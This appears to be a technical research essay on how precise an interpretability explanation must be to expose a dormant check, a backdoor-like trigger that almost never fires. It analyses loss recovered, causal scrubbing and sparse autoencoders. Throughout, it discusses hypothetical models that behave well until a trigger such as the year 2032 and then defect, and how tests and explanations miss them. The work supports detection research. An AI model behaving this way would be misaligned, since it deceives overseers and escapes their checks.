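# How precise must an explanation of a neural network be to reveal a check that almost never fires?

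## What a dormant check is and where it leaves traces

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on numbers that a training process has adjusted, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Watching what it does is much easier than working out how it arrives at its outputs, and some of what it computes may hardly ever affect them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) is a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. It describes a language model that estimates the current year on every input. The model behaves exactly as its developers want while the estimate is below 2032, but does something completely different once the estimate reaches 2032.

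The part of the model that compares the year with 2032 is a dormant check: a computation inside a network that tests for a rare condition and almost always returns "not triggered". The condition on the input that makes it return "yes" is the trigger. If x is the input and f the whole network, then

f(x) = g(x) when c(x) = 0, and f(x) = h(x) when c(x) = 1.

Here c is the check, g is the ordinary behavior, and h is the behavior when the check fires. The firing rate, p, is the probability that c(x) = 1 when x comes from a stated input distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible input. An example of an input distribution is "a random page of news text from 2025".

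This definition does not require bad intent. Ordinary software has many branches for leap years and odd file formats, and a network may well learn similar ones. The worrying cases are those where g is harmless and h is not. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* studies pairs of functions, g and f in the notation above, that disagree on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs but differ on a secret trigger. ARC is concerned that ordinary training could produce such a pair without an attacker deliberately planting a backdoor. The resulting system would perform well during training and badly when there are clues that training is over. ARC calls inputs with such clues "defection triggers". A system like this can be optimal on the training distribution, in which case training does not select against it.

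### Testing a network and explaining it

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network as a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, starting with the input and ending with the output. The lists in between hold the activations, which change with every input. The weights are the numbers inside the layers, and they stay fixed once training ends. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative sum with zero.

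Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error averaged over many inputs. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment. Its loss on one prediction, measured in nats, is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when q is one half and 6.9 nats when q is one in a thousand.

Testing a network means running it on some inputs and assuming that the others are similar. Explaining it, as the term is used here, means describing how it computes its outputs precisely enough to predict a stated quantity about its behavior, such as its average loss or how often a check fires. *Competing with sampling* (2025), a post on ARC's research program, illustrates the difference. Suppose a function of n yes/no variables returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs checked, while the only available argument about its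 structure gives an estimated average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. An estimator that relies on structure should give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred checked inputs and keeps the default estimate of 0 for the rest.

According to the post, if the function really does always return 1, a short explanation of this fact should exist, and the estimator may report 1 only after receiving it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends this rule to every part of a network, so nobody may assume that the unseen behavior of the whole model or of a single neuron resembles the behavior they have seen. The rule is useful for estimating the probability of rare events. If an event needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, someone who knows this can measure the conditions separately, with about three million samples, and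 multiply to get 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only watches for the event would need about 10¹⁸ samples, as *Competing with sampling* points out.

An explanation in this sense can be as large as the network and unreadable to people, but the standard is still demanding. The test cases in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC considers even these challenging to explain fully.

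### A check made of coin flips

The year 2032 is an awkward trigger to calculate with. A simpler check fires only when k independent yes/no conditions all hold. Each condition is true on half of inputs, so the firing rate is p = (1/2)ᵏ.

| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate p | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, about one in a million | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, about one in a trillion |
| Chance of any firing in 10,000 inputs | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 110 million |
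| Chance of any firing in a billion inputs | practically certain | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Inputs needed for a 95% chance of one firing | 3.1 million | 3.3 trillion |

A single neuron can check whether k conditions are all true. Suppose one layer has k activations, each equal to 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer adds them up, subtracts k − 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. If k = 20, the neuron outputs 19 − 19 = 0 when nineteen conditions are true and 20 − 19 = 1 when all twenty are. Later layers can use that 1 to switch from g to h.

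*Competing with sampling* includes a similar problem, which is to estimate how often a random direction x has a nonnegative dot product with all k given vectors. Each condition holds for half of all directions. If the vectors are perpendicular, the conditions are independent and the answer is (1/2)ᵏ. If the vectors point in random directions, the answer will differ somewhat. ARC has an algorithm for this problem that does at least as well as sampling, but it took some work to find. This suggests that even a check made of coin flips is not entirely trivial to analyze once the flips are slightly correlated.

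### Where a check that never fires can still show

The check has very little effect on the network's average loss. Let Δ be the average extra loss of f over g on inputs where the check fires. Over the whole distribution, the average loss of f then differs from that of g by pΔ. Even if Δ is 10 nats, a very large error on a single prediction, the difference is 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats for k = 20 and 9.1 × 10⁻¹² nats for k = 40. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, the check with k = 20 has about a 99% chance of never firing, in which case f and g produce identical outputs and their measured losses don't differ at all.

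The check may also affect the activations while it returns "no". In the construction above, about ten of the twenty conditions are true at any time, and which ten keeps changing. This makes the conditions easy to observe, unlike the result of the check, because the neuron that combines them stays at zero. Hilton imagines a similar arrangement for the 2032 model, in which one neuron checks the president's name, two others check other details, and the bad behavior follows only if all three fire together. Someone who found that arrangement would know the bad behavior was possible without having an input that causes it.

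How useful this trace is depends on how the network does the computation. If it combines the conditions in stages, a neuron that represents "the first ten all hold" will be active on one input in 1,024, or about ten times in a test set of 10,000, and an observer could use it to trace part of the computation. The network may also use the individual conditions for other purposes. A language model has many ordinary reasons to represent the year, so finding that it does is weak evidence of a check on the year. Methods that learn to describe activations from typical data may also miss features that matter only in rare cases. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which could be very informative about whether a system will do something catastrophic but almost useless for describing what it does on a normal day.

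Then there is the plain fact that the check returned "no" every time. This is easy to overlook because it changes nothing, but it is a fact about a computation and it could have been otherwise. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a small logic circuit with eight inputs that turns out to return TRUE in all 256 possible cases. A person with no explanation might have expected TRUE or FALSE with equal chance in each case, so the constant output carries 256 bits of surprise. (In that circuit the reason is that one half computes the exact opposite of the other half, and a final OR gate joins them.)

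Suppose someone has located the check c inside the network and knows that it returns yes or no, but nothing about its structure. If they give each answer a probability of one half, then 10,000 "no" answers in a row have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 10,000 bits of surprise. The check has exactly zero effect on the network's outputs on this test set, so an explanation that only has to predict those outputs can leave c out without losing accuracy. An explanation that also has to cover c's own answers must account for the 10,000 bits.

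The figure of 10,000 bits depends on the default of one half. It also assumes that the run of "no" needs explaining, which is disputed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), written after he left ARC, Matolcsi points out that some facts about a network, such as "Obama" following "Barack", are brute facts from the training data. He argues that if "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" can also count as a brute fact, the explanation brings us no closer to safety.

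### Rare on which inputs?

A computation that has never affected anything is still worth looking for, because p depends on both the check and the input distribution. For the 2032 model, p is close to zero on text from 2025 and close to one on text from 2033, even if the weights stay the same.

The coin-flip check is just as sensitive. If users or the world change so that each condition is true on 90% of inputs instead of half, the firing rate rises from one in a million to 12% for k = 20, and from one in a trillion to 1.5% for k = 40. Correlation can also raise the firing rate, even if each condition is still true half the time. If all forty conditions start to hold or fail together, the check fires on half of all inputs.

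Correlations of this kind often can't be found by examining the network alone. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and that depends on the people who write them. The Alignment Research Center accepts that facts like these have to be measured, such as how often users want help with homework rather than with a relationship. A check's firing rate therefore means very little unless the input distribution is stated.

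Even with no shift, a check that never fired in testing may fire in deployment, because deployment usually lasts much longer. The Alignment Research Center notes that a system could act catastrophically at a constant rate that is low enough for it to get through training but high enough that a catastrophe will probably happen eventually. At a billion inputs a day, the check with k = 20 would fire about 950 times a day, and the one with k = 40 about once every three years.

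Trying likely candidates may not reveal the trigger. For the 2032 model, testers would need documents that appear to come from the future, and Hilton doubts that this would work, because altered dates on old newspaper articles leave inconsistencies that a capable model would probably notice. Some triggers cannot be found this way even in principle. Matolcsi recalls an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code breakers. Testers who do not have the factors cannot write that input, and any distribution they construct gives it a negligible probability, but someone will presumably find the factors one day.

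A clean test record is also weak evidence of how rarely a check fires. If a check fires once in 100,000 inputs, 10,000 runs have a 90% chance of never triggering it. That chance is practically 100% if the check fires once in a trillion inputs, so a clean record barely favors the lower rate.

### How good an explanation has to be

The remaining option is to explain the network well enough that the check has to appear. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asked how much of a model one would need to understand to be sure of not missing a deceptive mechanism, and considered 90%, 99% and 99.99% without settling on one. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between researchers, had earlier suggested 99% or "many nines", partly because the unexplained remainder could contain the dangerous part. One participant doubted that there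 was a single threshold.

There is probably no single threshold of precision that applies to every score, because a percentage means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Loss recovered, for instance, is the share of a network's performance that survives when the explanation replaces the part it explains, and there is no obvious way to convert it into bits of surprise. But we can define a threshold, S₀, for any one score and input distribution. S₀ is the best score that an explanation can reach if it omits the check c and so describes the network as if it were g on all inputs. Only a score above S₀ guarantees that an explanation contains the check in some form. S₀ has to be worked out separately for each way of scoring. If the score depends only on outputs and is measured on 10,000 inputs on which the check never fired, S₀ is a perfect score.

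## Loss recovered and the share that belongs to the check

The most common way to score an explanation of a language model is to let the explanation do part of the model's work and see how much worse the predictions get. Researchers run the model on the same text three times. One run is ordinary and gives the original loss. In another they ablate some part of the model, which means overwriting its activations with values that carry little or no information about the input. In the remaining run they overwrite the same activations with the values that the explanation predicts. Then

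loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) / (ablated loss − original loss).

An explanation that predicts text as well as the original model scores 100%, and one that does no better than the ablation scores 0%.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a typical protocol, intervening at a single layer on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each (tokens are words or word fragments). The ablated run sets that layer's activations to zero, and the other run replaces them with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A separate score, reconstruction error, measures how closely the rewritten activations match the real ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the same formula, though it treats a good balance between accuracy and sparsity as necessary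 but not sufficient.

Suppose a model has an original loss of 3 nats and an ablated loss of 12 nats. An explanation that brings the loss to 3.18 nats recovers 98% of the 9-nat difference.

### How the ablation moves the score

A loss of 12 nats is worse than the 10.8 nats a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. Zero ablation can do this much damage because zero is an arbitrary value for most activations. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zero ablation pushes the network into states it never normally reaches, which exaggerates the effect of the ablation and makes whatever is measured against it look better.

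Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average, is a harder baseline because the average already contains the most common features. If it raised the example model's loss to 7 nats instead of 12, the same explanation would score 95.5% instead of 98%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other options, including resample ablation, which uses the activation from a different input, and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

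These choices strongly affect published results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies of circuits, the parts of a model that supposedly carry out a given task, and found that no two used the same method. Seemingly minor changes of method often led to very different scores. They also note that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave constant information in place.

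This matters for a dormant check because its output is nearly constant. The neuron that combines the twenty coin flips outputs 0 on nearly every input. Its mean is about one millionth, and a value borrowed from another input will almost certainly be 0. Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore barely change the neuron's output on ordinary text, and under all three it would appear to do nothing.

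### The threshold for the coin-flip check

Suppose for now that the check helps the model, perhaps by recognizing a rare passage the model has memorized. When the check fires, the model predicts the text 10 nats better than it would without it. An explanation that is perfect except for omitting the check loses those 10 nats on a fraction p of inputs, an average of 10p nats. For k = 20, this is about a millionth of the 9 nats at stake, so the explanation scores 99.9999%. We call this score S₀, the best possible without the check.

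| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of omitting the check | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² nats |
| S₀ if the ablated loss is 12 nats | 99.9999% | 99.9999999999% |
| S₀ if the ablated loss is 7 nats | 99.9998% | 99.9999999998% |

The choice of ablation greatly affects ordinary scores but hardly changes the threshold, which is so high because the check almost never fires.

To get above that score, an explanation must also be almost perfect everywhere else. The explanation that scored 98% loses 0.18 nats, about 19,000 times the loss from omitting the check with k = 20. Adding the check would raise its score to 98.0001%. Nobody could tell from a score of 98%, or of 99.9%, whether the explanation includes the check.

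The checks that people worry about probably don't help the model predict text. If the model's loss rises by 10 nats when the check fires, an explanation without the check predicts text slightly better than the model does and scores 100.0001%. Adding the check lowers the score to 100%. In this case, no score guarantees that an explanation includes the check, and anyone who selects explanations by loss recovered has a very slight incentive to leave it out.

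Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring disagreement instead of loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token and is zero only if those probabilities are identical. If the divergence is 10 nats on inputs where the check fires, omitting the check adds about 10⁻⁵ nats to the average, whether the model predicts better with the check or without it. The change is now always positive, but it is as small as before.

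### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a much stricter test than simple ablation. The researcher writes an explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The explanation then implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a neuron supposedly only checks whether a number is greater than 3, we should be able to replace its activation on one input with such a number with its activation on any other such input. If a part of the model is irrelevant according to the explanation, we should be able to replace its activation with its activation on any input.

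The algorithm makes all of these replacements together. It works backward from the output, and at each step it picks a random input from those the explanation treats as equivalent. If the loss stays the same, the explanation passes.

Few explanations do well. Redwood tested a popular account of induction heads, the parts of a language model that predict "B" after "A" if "AB" appeared earlier. In a two-layer model, the simple account recovered 35% of the performance. It recovered 86% after several refinements, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. An explanation of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance recovered 72% when it combined three claims, and 84% or 88% when it combined only two, depending on which two. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of the two requirements of causal scrubbing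 was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

The meaning of such numbers is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, wrote a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret them. He still considers the metric by far the most reasonable one available, and says that the poor scores it gave helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability.

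For the coin-flip check, the extra strictness makes very little difference. An explanation that omits the check implies that the check's answer is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces that answer with the one from a random input. If the check never fires in the dataset, scrubbing replaces "no" with "no", and the explanation passes. If it fires occasionally, inputs that contain the trigger almost always receive a "no", and about the same number of ordinary inputs receive a "yes". If each of these mistakes adds 10 nats to the loss, the penalty doubles and S₀ for k = 20 falls from 99.9999% to 99.9998%. If the check is harmful and adds 10 nats to the loss wherever it fires, the two effects cancel out and the average loss doesn't change.

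Redwood acknowledges that the algorithm can only make replacements that the data allow. Their example is a text with a certain first name at three positions and a certain last name at the positions that follow. There is probably only one such text on the web, so there is nothing to swap it with. Scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two features that always coincide in the dataset, so it cannot tell a check that never fires in the dataset from the constant answer "no".

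Redwood suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whichever way changes the model's behavior most. The adversary could require each of the k conditions to be drawn from a different input, producing combinations that no single input has. But if the conditions are independent coin flips, all k would still be true together only once in 2ᵏ attempts.

Choosing the ablation itself adversarially may be more promising. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into thousands of simple pieces and estimate which are necessary on each input. They require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In the coin-flip check, the neuron would fire on ordinary inputs if an adversary removed only the subtraction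 of k − 1. This kind of test could therefore in principle expose a dormant check without its trigger, if the decomposition covers the subtraction. Present decompositions are not robust enough for this. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps.

### A perfect score on a clean test

The thresholds in the table are for a score averaged over the whole input distribution, but researchers measure the score on a finite sample. The protocol with 1,000 passages of 128 tokens covers 128,000 tokens. If each token counts as one input, there is about an 89% chance that the check with k = 20 fires on none of them, in which case S₀ is exactly 100%.

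A sample in which the check never fires puts an upper limit on its firing rate. If the inputs are independent, a check with firing rate p stays silent on all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So if the check has not fired in n inputs, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For n = 10,000 the bound is 3 in 10,000, more than 300 times the actual firing rate for k = 20. If omitting the check adds 10 nats of loss whenever it fires, an explanation that scored 100% on this sample might have a true score of only 99.97%. Supporting a claim of 99.9999% takes about 3 million clean inputs, and supporting the corresponding claim for k = 40 takes about 3 trillion. The same numbers of inputs give a 95% chance of seeing the check fire, so loss recovered cannot reveal the check any sooner than plain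 testing would, even though it also requires an explanation.

In practice the bound is weaker still, because tokens from the same document are not independent. It also applies only to the distribution the sample came from. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition of understanding, which includes being able to predict a network's behavior "even on arbitrary inputs", and an average over ordinary text is a poor test of that ability.

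### The argument over 99%

Much of the debate about how good explanations need to be goes back to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the 2023 dialogue that set the required standard at 99% or higher. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to reverse-engineer networks by identifying what their parts do. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on causal scrubbing, were skeptical of it. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, defended it, and Oliver Habryka moderated.

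The skeptics mainly complained that most of the loss recovered comes from easy predictions. Measured from a mean-ablation baseline, GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss, because basic grammar and common phrases account for so much of the loss. An explanation could score very well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. Greenblatt roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that reaches 90% may therefore cover only behavior that never presented a safety concern.

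Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that 99% was necessary. He expects models to be a large stack of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, so reaching 99% would be extraordinary. He thinks explaining an important part or the gist of a mechanism can still be useful. His best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. An explanation of that head recovered 77% of its effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. He also suggested that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy ablations rather than gaps in the explanation, since any ablation moves the model away from its normal activations. The skeptics saw no reason to assume this and thought the simplest cause of a bad score was that the explanation was wrong in some important way.

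In reply, Nanda doubted that GPT-4 was 1% better than GPT-3.5 everywhere. He thought it got a few crucial places right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and that researchers could study those places directly. He may well be right, which would make targeted work on known abilities more worthwhile. But an average over all text would then dilute the differences that matter. A dormant check is the extreme case, because nobody knows which places to study.

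The two sides were closer on that problem than the argument about 99% suggests. Nanda was pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one, and thought this would need something like 99.9%. The skeptics argued that even a complete translation of the model into a huge program with understandable variables might not help, because parts that are harmless on their own could interact in unforeseen ways. They did not expect such evidence to shift the odds against deception by more than a factor of ten, which would lower a 10% chance that a model is deceptive to about 1%.

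They were more hopeful about finding positive evidence. Interpretability might produce an input that makes a model try to take over, and that input would be convincing regardless of how much of the loss the explanation recovered. They proposed a test that is much like the search for a dormant check. Some researchers would train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever the text contains incorrect code, and others would try to work out the condition from the model's internals. Nanda thought good sparse autoencoders might make this feasible by exposing surprising connections to a "sad tone" feature. Habryka suggested looking for obvious warning signs, such as features related to murder and deception becoming active after an innocuous question. The skeptics replied that a simple classifier trained on the activations would probably do this better.

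In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, John Wentworth accepted 99% as a day-to-day rule of thumb but added that many nines might be needed where a lot of information is involved. Rohin Shah observed that nobody reaches 99% with a reasonably sparse explanation, even for single pieces of behavior.

Some defenders of the field argue that understanding the largest circuits will be enough. If 20% of a model's circuits account for 80% of its performance, and deception requires coordination across much of the network, then understanding those circuits has a good chance of revealing deception. The usual objection is that performance here is measured by loss, and a great deal of important cognition goes into the last 0.01 bits of it. In the example with 9 nats at stake, 0.01 bits is less than 0.1% of the score but more than 700 times what the check with k = 20 contributes,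 so an explanation that captured nearly all of this cognition could still omit the check.

In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now regards interpretability as one useful tool among many. A 99% requirement is not sensible for such a tool, but it is still the minimum for anyone who wants to conclude from an explanation that something is absent.

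### Converting lost loss into training compute

One response to the skeptics' complaint about easy credit is to measure the lost performance in training compute. Researchers record the original model's loss throughout training and fit a curve. They then find the point on the curve where the loss equals that of the finished model with the explanation substituted. If that point comes a tenth of the way through training, the explanation recovers 10% of the compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses the same conversion to compare variants of a model. It explains that raw differences in loss are misleading because loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so the same gap can represent very different amounts of training.

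Greenblatt has proposed that a very good explanation of a randomly chosen part of a model should account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to it. Roughly, this means that a model rebuilt from such explanations would perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. He estimates that this corresponds to well above 99% of loss recovered.

To see why, suppose loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, and the finished model has a loss of 3 nats. A model trained with 90% of the compute would have a loss of 3.016 nats. If the ablated loss is 12 nats, that model recovers 99.8% of the loss. The explanation that scored 98% would only match a model trained with 31% of the compute.

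The best-known measurement gave an even larger contrast. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4 and substituted its output for the activations at one layer. The substitution recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

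Few researchers have reported this figure since. Bushnaq and colleagues report it for a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and an original loss of 2.71 nats. With only the pieces that their method marks as necessary on each input, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02 nats, equivalent to training with 8–12% of the original compute. When they scale down the other pieces by random amounts instead of removing them, the figure is 27%. With every piece active, it is 82%, at a loss of 2.72 nats, but using every piece explains little about any particular input. Even a loss increase of about 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to a reduction of nearly a fifth in training compute.

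These results are some progress, because they cover all 24 weight matrices that the method decomposes, whereas the GPT-4 autoencoder replaced a single layer. It is doubtful whether they extend to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the same method to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A language model was then asked to spot the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% when the pieces came from the paper's own method.

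Converting loss recovered to compute lowers the threshold somewhat for the coin-flip check. On the illustrative curve, a small shortfall in loss recovered corresponds to a shortfall in compute about 60 times as large. An explanation that omits the check would therefore be worth 99.994% of the compute for k = 20 and 99.999999994% for k = 40. These thresholds are lower than the 99.9999% and 99.9999999999% for loss recovered, but still far above the 8–27% that explanations reach today.

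It also matters whether training ever rewarded the check. In a training run of a trillion inputs, the check with k = 20 would fire about 950,000 times, so training could have built it because it reduced the loss, and it would correspond to some small amount of compute. The check with k = 40 would fire about once, so it is much more likely to be a by-product of something else the model learned, or the work of an attacker. If a check never fired in training, the loss is the same with and without it, so it corresponds to zero compute. If the check fired occasionally and did harm, an explanation that leaves it out would appear to be worth more than 100% of the compute.

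Greenblatt's proposal includes the condition that the bits an explanation leaves out should not be predictably more or less important than the bits it covers. That may be a fair assumption for ordinary abilities, and 90% would then mean roughly what it seems to mean. The condition fails for a dangerous dormant check, which is worth almost no training compute but could be the most important thing to know about the model. A high score gives no reason to think the condition holds unless the explanation targets the rare event itself instead of the average loss.

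## What sparse autoencoders keep and what they leave in the error

Many of the explanations that researchers score by loss recovered come from sparse autoencoders. But sparse autoencoders are usually trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately, without regard to the model's loss. A check that hardly affects the average loss could therefore be represented in the autoencoder's dictionary, if it adds a large enough signal to the activations often enough.

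### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the best-known early attempt on a large model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The autoencoders work on the activations halfway through the model, a list of numbers x that each layer reads and adds to.

The encoder has a direction eᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each latent i. It measures how far x points in that direction and replaces negative results with zero:

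fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The numbers fᵢ(x) form the sparse code. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, but on average fewer than 300 were above zero on any one token. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code. It multiplies each latent's output direction dᵢ by the latent's number and adds everything to a constant d₀:

x̂ = d₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

If the output directions all have length 1, training minimizes the average of

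‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that use many latents or large values, and λ sets how strongly. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input.

### What a latent for the trigger saves

Suppose the check fires on a fraction p of inputs, and each time adds a signal of size a to the activations in a direction that no existing latent covers. Missing this signal raises the squared error on those inputs by a², so adding a latent for that direction lowers the average squared error by p·a².

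The sparsity penalty changes this only slightly. If the new latent outputs f when the check fires, the remaining error is (a − f)² and the penalty is λf. Their sum is smallest at f = a − λ/2, where the latent reduces the total loss by (a − λ/2)² per firing. A signal smaller than λ/2 doesn't get a latent, because adding one would not reduce the loss. But the penalty doesn't single out rare signals, because a latent adds nothing to it while off. With unlimited latents and data, even a very rare trigger would get its own latent.

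A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hold only a limited number of directions, so training fills it with those that most reduce the average squared reconstruction error. A direction for a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs reduces this error a thousandth as much as one for an equally large feature that occurs once in a thousand. The trigger would have to be about 32 times as large to make up the difference, or about 33,000 times as large if it occurred once in 2^40 inputs (k = 40).

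If the trigger never occurs in the autoencoder's training data, using a latent to represent it doesn't reduce the training loss, so nothing in training pushes a latent to do so. Cao and colleagues trained their decompositions on 2 billion tokens, which is common for this kind of research. If each token counts as one input, the check with k = 20 would fire about 1,900 times in that much text, while the check with k = 40 would have about a 1 in 550 chance of firing even once.

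Reconstruction is usually scored by the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. We can use this measure to calculate S₀, the best score without the check. In the table, we generously assume that the check's signal is as large as all the other activations combined.

| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error saved, if a = 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| S₀ as a share of variance | 99.9999% | 99.9999999999% |
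| Expected firings in 2 billion tokens | 1,900 | 0.002 |

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. An unexplained 35% would be about 370,000 times the variance that the check with k = 20 could contribute.

A more realistic signal would be smaller and would save even less, because the saving depends on a². A check can write a faint signal that later layers amplify. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that autoencoders trained only on activation values tend to neglect features with small activations but a strong influence on the output. At a tenth of the usual size, a one-in-a-million trigger saves only as much as a full-size feature that occurs once in 100 million inputs.

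### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues measured how rare a concept can be before a dictionary lacks a latent for it. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five most active latents. Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. They compared the results with how often the concept's name occurred in text similar to the training data.

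Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents in use. (The largest dictionary had only about 12 million in use, because 65% of its latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.)

This is roughly what the p·a² calculation predicts. If all concepts have signals of the same size, a dictionary of N latents should contain the N most frequent concepts. In many kinds of data, the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern called Zipf's law. If concepts follow it too, the frequency cutoff should fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation but call it speculative.

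The smallest dictionary had 1,048,576 (2²⁰) latents, nearly all of them in use. The check with k = 20 would therefore have had about an even chance of getting a latent in the smallest dictionary and a good chance in the largest. The check with k = 40 would need about a trillion latents in use, some 90,000 times as many as the largest dictionary had. It would also need far more data, about 10¹⁵ tokens if training takes a thousand examples to form a latent.

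These estimates are probably optimistic for a dormant check. The concepts in the study are names that people write about, so representing them clearly is useful to a model. Even so, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. They also could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's own matters, since the two datasets were very similar. A rare concept may be missing from the autoencoder partly because the model represents it weakly.

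Even a perfect latent for the check might go unnoticed. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it never activated in 10 million tokens. If k = 40, a latent for the check would have a 1 in 110,000 chance of activating in that many tokens, so anyone who discards dead latents would almost certainly discard it.

A latent's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that it will be absent from the next. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in runs with limited compute, the reconstruction score can appear to have settled while the dictionary is barely reproducible across random seeds.

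### What the error consists of

If the dictionary omits the trigger's direction, the trigger's signal ends up in the error, along with everything else the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most of the error seems to be of a different kind, so the signal may be hard to find there.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted linear formulas on 150,000 of them and tested the formulas on the rest. The formulas could typically predict 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error from the original activations alone. They predicted less of the variation in the error vector itself, between 15% and 72%. Large and small autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

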